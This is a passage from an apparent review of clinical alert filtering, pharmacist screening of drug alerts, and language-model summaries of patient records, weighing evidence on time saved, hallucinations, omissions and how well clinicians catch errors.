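Software can instead use passive alerts, which do not interrupt clinicians and let them choose when to read. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) notes that scores on a dashboard interrupt people less but are easier to miss. The hospital in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) showed many of its drug alerts only when a doctor pressed a button to check the prescription. Most of the alerts were correct, but many were irrelevant to the patient, so doctors who pressed the button still had to pick out the relevant ones.

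### Filters that learn from dismissals

Some recent filters hide alerts that they predict a clinician will dismiss. In *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020) tested one on shingles vaccination reminders at a New York hospital system. The model used each clinician's past responses and details about the clinician and patient to estimate how likely each reminder was to get a response, and hid roughly the least likely half.

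The hospital switched the filter on and off in alternate weeks for six weeks. With the filter on, reminders fell by 42%, from about 6,124 a week to 3,541, while vaccine orders hardly changed, from 331 a week to 326. Three weeks of each was too little data to rule out a loss of about a tenth of the orders. The filter probably saved only a modest amount of time, because the reminder sat in a side tab that clinicians could ignore.

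More seriously, the filter treats a dismissal as evidence that the reminder was not worth showing. Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients who should have the vaccine. One orders it for 40 of them after a reminder, and the other ignores every reminder. Hiding all of the second doctor's reminders would halve the total without losing any orders. By the pilot's measures this would be a complete success, but the second doctor's patients would still be unvaccinated, and no reminder would prompt the doctor to reconsider.

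Drug alerts have the same problem. If clinicians override 900 of 1,000 alerts and 90 of those overrides are wrong, roughly the share in the American estimate above, a model that predicted overrides perfectly would hide all 900 alerts, including the 90 that clinicians should have followed. It would still score 100% for accuracy because its developers had trained it to predict clinicians' decisions, whether or not those decisions were right.

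Hiding those 90 alerts might not harm anyone at first, since clinicians were going to ignore them, but it could cause harm later. A doctor who learns more about an interaction might start to heed the alert, but cannot do so once it is hidden. The hospital also stops collecting evidence that could show the filter is wrong because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can measure how clinicians would have responded to a hidden alert.

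Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, built a model in Taiwan that used the patient's details, diagnosis and drug. It also used the physician's identity, which made it especially likely to learn personal habits. Given one alert that a physician accepted and one that a physician rejected, it ranked the accepted one higher 94% of the time. The model therefore predicted physicians' behaviour very well, but this does not show whether the rejected alerts were unimportant. The researchers proposed making the rejected alerts passive or leaving them out, and emailing each physician a weekly report of them. The report would keep the alerts visible, but it might arrive after the patient had taken the drug.

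Hospitals can reduce the circularity by using evidence other than clicks. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) uses evidence that the patient tolerates the drug. If a patient listed as allergic to penicillin has since taken it safely, the allergy alert is probably false whether or not doctors override it. A hospital could also keep showing a random sample of the alerts its filter would hide and have experts review doctors' responses.

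People can also examine why clinicians dismiss an alert before changing it. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC) used a model to explain dismissals and suggest improvements to the alert rules. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) reports that some dismissals came from problems with workflow, training or staffing. A filter trained only on clicks would have hidden those alerts without fixing those problems.

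### Recent results and the role of pharmacists

Newer systems raise fewer alerts, and clinicians accept more of them. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) is a prospective study of MedGuard, which checks whether prescriptions match the patient's recorded diagnoses. MedGuard raised alerts for about 10,000 of 438,596 prescriptions (2.28%), and doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. This acceptance rate is high, but doctors responded to some of the accepted alerts by adding a missing diagnosis to the record rather than changing a drug. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether MedGuard made patients safer.

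Hospitals can also send alerts to pharmacists, who check them before interrupting a doctor. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) describes one such system, which raised alerts in 19% to 32% of cases, depending on the test. Between 14% and 57% of the alerts were correct, so at worst a pharmacist would check about seven to find one real problem. The paper cites an earlier study of a different system, where screening by pharmacists raised the share of correct alerts from 20% to 71%. Doctors would then see far fewer false alerts, but pharmacists would still have to read every alert.

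Reviewing overridden alerts can yield little. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 88% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. Pharmacists made a recommendation for only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, although doctors accepted most of these recommendations. Nearly half of all the alerts concerned a single combination of blood thinners, so improving that one rule might have saved more time than adding another reviewer.

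Pharmacists can also find faults in the software. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026), the software flagged almost no inappropriate children's doses of a nasal spray because it processed the dosage field inconsistently. After pharmacists found the cause and corrected the rules, it flagged about a thousand times as many. A filter trained on dismissed alerts could not have found this fault, because the missed doses produced no alerts to dismiss.

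### What applies to sensor alerts

The kidney and warfarin trials show that an alert can change what clinicians do without helping patients. This applies to sensor alerts too, so a hospital that tests them should measure patients' outcomes as well as response times. The hospital can also use hidden alerts for comparison, as several of the continuous monitoring trials did.

Override rates transfer much less well to sensor alerts. A doctor who sees a drug alert is already thinking about the patient's prescription and can answer with one click. A sensor alert may reach a nurse who is washing another patient, and she may have to cross the ward to check it. If she does not come, she may have judged the alert unimportant or been unable to leave.

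A hard stop lets software hold a prescription until a doctor answers an alert. Bedside monitoring has no real equivalent, because software cannot stop a patient's oxygen from falling. An alarm that staff could not silence would only keep interrupting them.

Repeated alerts also differ in how much new information they provide. A second flu vaccine reminder usually adds nothing for the doctor, but a nurse who sees a second low-oxygen alert ten minutes after the first learns that the patient has not recovered. To reduce repeats, a hospital could update the first alert to show how long the problem has lasted, rather than hide the second.

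Having a pharmacist screen alerts is like having remote nurses check deterioration alerts. Both work best when the danger develops slowly enough for someone to read the patient's record first.

Filters trained on staff responses are even riskier for sensor alerts than for drug alerts. If a night shift is short of nurses and many alarms go unanswered, a model trained on those responses could learn to treat night-time alarms as unimportant and silence them when the fewest people are watching over patients. Developers can avoid this by training the filter on experts' judgements of whether each alarm was genuine, as Syed and Yasaei did for heart rhythm alarms.

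## Language-model summaries of patient records and sensor data

Even with few alerts, a clinician who opens a patient's record may face hundreds of notes and test results. A language model, software trained on large amounts of text to produce new text, can condense them into a page or less. BT-45 needed hand-written rules for the events it described, but a language model can work from notes on almost any subject.

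Hospitals also use language models as AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and write it up. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), for example, is a randomised trial of two scribes with 238 outpatient physicians. Results for scribes are a poor guide to summaries of existing data, which reduce reading rather than typing. A doctor can check a scribe's note against a conversation she has just had, but she may want a summary because she doesn't know the patient, which makes it harder to check. The evidence for summaries is also weaker, according to the review *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*.

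### From record to summary

The software first selects what the model will read. An early version of Epic's summary tool could read only 8,192 tokens, the short pieces into which a language model breaks text. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, quote a physician whose summary covered only two notes because of this limit. Newer tools can search far more text. Duke University's health system developed Scout, which works in steps. If a doctor asks how a drug affected a patient's blood tests, Scout can first find when doctors ordered the drug and then look for results from that period.

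A summary can omit important facts because the model never received the records containing them. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 Duke replaced Scout's option to search a patient's whole history with a two-year window. Searching the whole history had cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for a 30-day window. The search could now miss a severe drug reaction from three years ago unless a record from the past two years mentioned it.

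Next, the software converts the data into a form the model can use. Notes and laboratory results need little change, but language models handle long streams of sensor readings poorly. Ordinary code can reduce the readings to a few features, such as the lowest oxygen saturation and how long it lasted, or plot them for a model that reads images.

The model then writes the summary by following written instructions, called a prompt. Three Taiwanese hospitals use a separate prompt for each section of a nurse's handover, such as vital signs from the past 8 hours and laboratory results from the past 48 (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*). Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues had a model extract from patient records the facts that experts had listed for heart failure, then write a summary from those facts (2025, *Verifiable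 Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*). Such a list makes it harder to miss an expected fact, but the summary may leave out an important one that nobody listed.

Finally, the software links statements to their sources. In Scout, clicking a citation opens the passage or test result behind a statement. This helps a reader check that the model did not invent the statement, but the source may be out of date. When Duke's researchers checked some of Scout's answers by hand, the errors included statements based on an old note that a newer one contradicted.

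### One night, three readers

Suppose Mrs Hall, aged 74, is in her second night after bowel surgery. At 2:40 a.m., 40 minutes after a dose of the opioid oxycodone, her oxygen saturation falls to 87% and stays there for 12 minutes. The nurse sits her up and gives her oxygen. Between midnight and 6 a.m., her heart rate climbs from 84 to 104 and she passes little urine. A blood test at 5 a.m. shows that her creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 50% higher than the day before. Her drug chart still includes ibuprofen and ramipril, a blood pressure drug. The nurse has also changed a leaking dressing, and Mrs Hall is due for a scan at 10 a.m.

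| Reader | What the summary should put first |
|---|---|
| Nurse starting the day shift | On oxygen since 2:52 a.m., so recheck saturation and breathing; measure urine every hour; watch the leaking wound; scan at 10 a.m. |
| Ward doctor | Heart rate up from 84 to 104 in six hours, little urine, creatinine up by half and a new need for oxygen; consider bleeding, infection or dehydration |
| Pharmacist | Creatinine up by half; review ibuprofen and ramipril, which can make a kidney injury worse; oxycodone came shortly before the fall in oxygen and can build up when the kidneys fail |

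The nurse needs the scan time but the pharmacist has little use for it, so whether leaving it out counts as an omission depends on the reader. The doctor's summary also mixes recorded facts with possible explanations. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* recommends separating them, which would help the doctor notice that nobody has yet diagnosed an infection.

Some evidence suggests that one summary does not suit everyone. The Epic tool used the same prompt for emergency and primary care physicians, and Kahl and colleagues think this probably contributed to omissions. In *AI‐powered nursing handoffs*, by Vald, Sermet and colleagues, nurses rated a handover template and gave high scores to its patient profile, actions and safety sections.

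Summaries for nurses may also be harder to produce. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) describes two early pilots at Stanford. Two-thirds of the summaries for doctors at an ear, nose and throat clinic were usable, compared with one in eight of the shift summaries for nurses. The doctors' summaries drew on a year of notes, while the nurses' drew on charted measurements, medications and test results. Different people judged the two sets, so the gap may not be due to the difference in data alone.

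### Time saved with real records

The best evidence that summaries save time comes from *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, by Gao, Balu and colleagues. In the trial, twenty doctors, nurses and other staff from seven specialties each used real patients' records to complete ten tasks, such as filling in a form for a meeting about a cancer patient. They did five tasks with Scout and five with the ordinary record, starting with one or the other at random.

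The typical time per task fell from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the wait for Scout to respond. NASA-TLX workload fell from 33 to 24. Senior physicians scored the completed forms from 0 to 10 without knowing which method each participant had used. Completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout, while accuracy and relevance were about the same.

The participants rated their own performance as slightly worse with Scout, possibly because they were unsure whether they had checked its answers well enough. They did not know the patients beforehand, and a doctor on her third day with the same patient would probably save less time because she would have already read most of the record. Duke's staff both built and tested the tool, and they measured the quality of completed forms, not treatment decisions.

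Verma and colleagues found no clear time saving from summaries. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight heart failure patients, with or without a summary alongside the record. They took an average of 9.5 minutes with the summary and 10.3 without it. From the published averages, I estimate a 95% confidence interval of roughly three minutes saved to one minute lost, so the study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. About 87% of answers were correct with the summary and 88% without it.

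Physicians who relied more on the summary finished sooner, but this doesn't prove that the summary saved them time. They may have relied on it most for patients whose summaries contained the answers. Seven of the eight physicians said the summaries would save them time, but their measured times were less favourable.

Chen and colleagues compared computer logs from before and after three hospitals in Taiwan introduced AI-drafted nursing handovers. The average time per patient fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes to 1.2–2.5 minutes, depending on the hospital and shift. The hospitals reorganised the handover document at the same time, and the comparison had only one month of earlier data. Timing stopped when the nurse clicked "Confirm", so the logs don't show whether the nurse checked the draft quickly or hardly read it.

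A ten-week pilot at Stanford tested AI drafts of discharge summaries, which tell a patient's next doctors what happened in hospital. Five of seven physicians saved up to 2.9 minutes per summary, according to epocrates, but the saving was not statistically significant. TechTarget reports that the average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20, although three of ten physicians reported a higher mental load. *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (Stanford University, 2026) describes the time saved as modest compared with the effort physicians felt they had saved.

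Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR, Stanford's tool for asking questions about a patient's record, could save $2.2 million of staff time a year. They assumed that each query saves ten minutes but did not measure this. Using the 3.6 minutes saved per task in the Scout trial instead would lower the estimate to about $0.8 million.

### Invented statements and omissions

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state things that the record does not support. Shah and colleagues estimated that 719 ChatEHR summaries contained an average of 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, defining inaccuracies as statements that contradict the record. Half of the summaries had no more than one error of either kind. An earlier review of ChatEHR's mistakes found that it often confused the order of events, mixed up numbers or misreported who had done something.

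These estimates may be too high because another language model did the checking. Duke used a similar method on Scout, then had people review 187 statements from five answers. The checking model had marked 17 as unsupported, but the reviewers found that 11 of those were supported. Two more were correct but lacked a proper citation, which left four errors, or about 2% of the statements.

Omissions may be a larger problem than hallucinations. Ten physicians who tried Epic's tool commented on 147 summaries. Kahl and colleagues counted 46 comments about missing information and 5 about hallucinations. One summary did not mention that doctors were assessing the patient for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note given to the model. Hallucinations could also be serious. In one case, a summary described a narrowed heart valve as moderate when the note had called it severe.

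The tool in that study used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023, so its error rates are out of date. But newer models still leave out information. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and showed two clinicians ten possible omissions for each summary. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation of each item's context, which might have made some items seem more important.

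Clinicians also leave out important information, and GPT-4 was less likely to do so in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital and found the AI versions less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI ones. The Dutch physicians had probably treated many of the patients, while the clinicians in the simulation had only the records. AI summaries may therefore compare most favorably with those written by clinicians who don't know the patient.

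### Very little evidence from sensor streams

Almost all of this evidence concerns notes, test results and measurements that staff had already charted. The main direct test on sensor data is *Benchmarking LLM Summaries of Multimodal Clinical Time Series for Remote Monitoring* (2026), in which Shukla, Yuan and colleagues used 100 days of data from people with dementia living at home. They gave language models the same kind of data in three forms and counted how many abnormal readings the summaries reported:

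| What the model received | Abnormal readings reported | Abnormal spells of 30 minutes or more reported |
|---|---|---|
| Raw readings as text, four models | 0–2.1% | 0% |
| Calculated statistics, same four models | 18.8–36.7% | 0–60% |
| Charts with limits marked, one different model | 45.7% | 100% |

Converting the signals first clearly helped, but even the best version missed more than half of the abnormal readings. The statistics already included markers for abnormal values. If those markers used the same limits as the scoring, a simple program that printed every marked value would have scored close to 100%. A hospital could use ordinary code to list the abnormal readings and use the language model only to explain them in context.

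Shukla and colleagues used a more capable model for the charts than for the statistics, so charts may not be better than statistics. All the results for long spells are multiples of 20%, so there may have been as few as five such spells. The scoring counted any heart rate above 90 as abnormal, and it would be sensible to leave some of those readings out.

A summary's clarity did not indicate its quality. Given raw readings, one model scored 4 out of 5 for clarity but reported none of the abnormalities, whereas the chart version scored 2.7 for clarity. A nurse reading the clearer summary would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

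Other work on sensors is at an earlier stage. In *The anatomy of a personal health agent*, clinicians judged summaries that combined 30 people's wearable data, laboratory results and text. They rated 65% of the summaries as useful or very useful, but thought 15% could cause mild harm and 2% moderate to severe harm. Momin and Mansoor (2025), in *Cardia-AI*, tested a system that combines smartwatch readings with patient records, but on only two scenarios. *Mitigating Clinician Information Overload*, a Google paper, outlines how language models could combine records with remote monitoring, and is best treated as a proposal.

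*Women's Health Wearables* recommends that summaries of wearable data state the period covered, how complete the data are, the patient's usual values and any uncertainty. For Mrs Hall, "lowest saturation 87%" would be much less useful than "87% for 12 minutes, usually 95%, sensor worn for seven of eight hours".

### What it costs to check a summary

A summary saves time only if waiting for it, reading it and checking it take less time than reading the record. Clinicians in the primary care simulation took a median of 7 minutes 8 seconds to read a record. Scout's median response time in routine use was about 40 seconds, and the five answers that Duke's researchers checked by hand averaged 37 statements each. If a clinician reads the summary in a minute and takes ten seconds to check each statement, the times work out as follows:

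| Statements checked | Total time | Compared with reading the record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 min 40 s | 5 min 28 s saved |
| 12 of 37 | 3 min 40 s | 3 min 28 s saved |
| All 37 | 7 min 50 s | 42 s lost |

The reading and checking times are assumptions, and the other figures come from different tools and tasks. Still, the calculation suggests that participants in the Scout trial did not check everything, because 37 checks at ten seconds each would take longer than the six minutes they typically spent on the whole task. Source links make each check faster, and they help most with long records. If a record took half an hour to read, checking all 37 statements would still save about 22 minutes.

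Omissions are harder to check for because there is no statement to click on. To be sure a summary has left out nothing important, the clinician has to read the record, so the summary saves no time.

Software can search for omissions instead. Lin and colleagues trained a detector on past discharge summaries to recognize the kinds of sentences clinicians tend to include. It picks the 100 sentences in a new record that seem most worth including, then uses a language model to find which of them are missing from the summary. This takes under 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents. However, the detector shares a weakness with filters trained on dismissed alerts. If doctors have habitually left out something important, it may learn to ignore it.

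### Whether clinicians catch the errors

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested whether warnings help people correct summaries. Their software marks summary sentences that may be unsupported and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. Three clinicians each reviewed 25 summaries, and chance determined whether a summary came with these flags:

| | Without flags | With flags |
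|---|---|---|
| Omissions that clinicians found themselves | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| Omissions that clinicians found or software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Hallucinated sentences that clinicians removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Average minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Without flags, the clinicians missed about half of the omissions and left about half of the hallucinated sentences unchanged, even though their task was to look for errors. A clinician on a busy ward might well catch fewer. One of the three found only 20% of omissions, while another found 70%, so a hospital can't assume that every reader will catch errors equally well.

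The paper emphasises the rise from 50.4% to 79.0%, but the 79.0% includes flagged omissions that the clinicians did not mark as important. The share of omissions that the clinicians found on their own rose by about ten percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates, and editing reduced omissions by about the same amount with or without flags, so the flags may not have improved the final summaries. All three clinicians were co-authors, and a language model had classified which sentences counted as errors.

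Flags can add to what doctors have to read. For doctor–patient conversations, the current version of the software marks about 15 of 52 source sentences as possible omissions. For one hospital's discharge summaries, it marks an average of 236 of 358. A summary helps a doctor little if checking it means reading two-thirds of the record. The researchers could reduce the number of flags by accepting more missed omissions, the same trade-off alarm designers face.

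Better models could make over-reliance worse. In the experiments on alarms described earlier, people checked less as the software became more reliable. If 2% of statements are wrong, a doctor could check dozens without finding a mistake and reasonably decide to stop. Kahl and colleagues note that physicians remain responsible for verifying summaries, but they may not have time to do it.

Source links and stated uncertainty are sensible precautions, but their effects are largely unmeasured. Physicians in the heart failure study valued the references but disliked scrolling to the bottom of the page to find them. Both that study and the Scout trial included sources with every AI summary, so neither can show how many errors the links helped people catch. Researchers could test this by planting errors in summaries and randomly showing or hiding the links.

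### Relief from reading or another text to read

Summaries should be compared with how clinicians read records now, which is often imperfectly. In the heart failure study, physicians who had only the record got about 12% of answers wrong. A summary can also include information that nobody would have had time to look for. Shah and colleagues describe a lymph node biopsy that remained undiagnosed after almost 70 laboratory stains. ChatEHR found an earlier cancer diagnosis from another hospital, which helped specialists reach a firm diagnosis. This is one user's success story, but it shows how a summary could improve a decision as well as save time.

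But a summary replaces reading only if the clinician would otherwise have read those notes. If she would have skipped them, the summary adds a minute to her work, though it may still be worth reading. *The Daily Dose* (2026) evaluated daily summaries for staff in a radiation oncology department. Staff estimates of the time saved varied widely, and the summaries did not consistently reduce the time staff spent on records. Wells and Park, who describe a composite nurse who had to correct AI summaries, argue that technical benchmarks alone can't show whether such a tool is worthwhile.

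Summaries can also make the record longer when doctors copy them into notes. A model that later summarizes the record may treat the copied text as a source, repeat any error in it, and link to the note. A clinician who followed the link would find the same error there, and the note would seem to confirm it. Hospitals could reduce this risk by labelling AI-written text and linking it to the original measurement or note.

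Larger trials may give a clearer answer. UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day randomised trial of Epic's summaries with 284 outpatient physicians, and Veeva lists a randomised trial of a tool called Evidently. NYU Langone plans to randomise clinicians to use or not use its AI drafts and to measure note quality and time spent charting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. To show whether summaries relieve overload, such trials would need to measure how long clinicians still spend in the original notes and how many important facts they miss.
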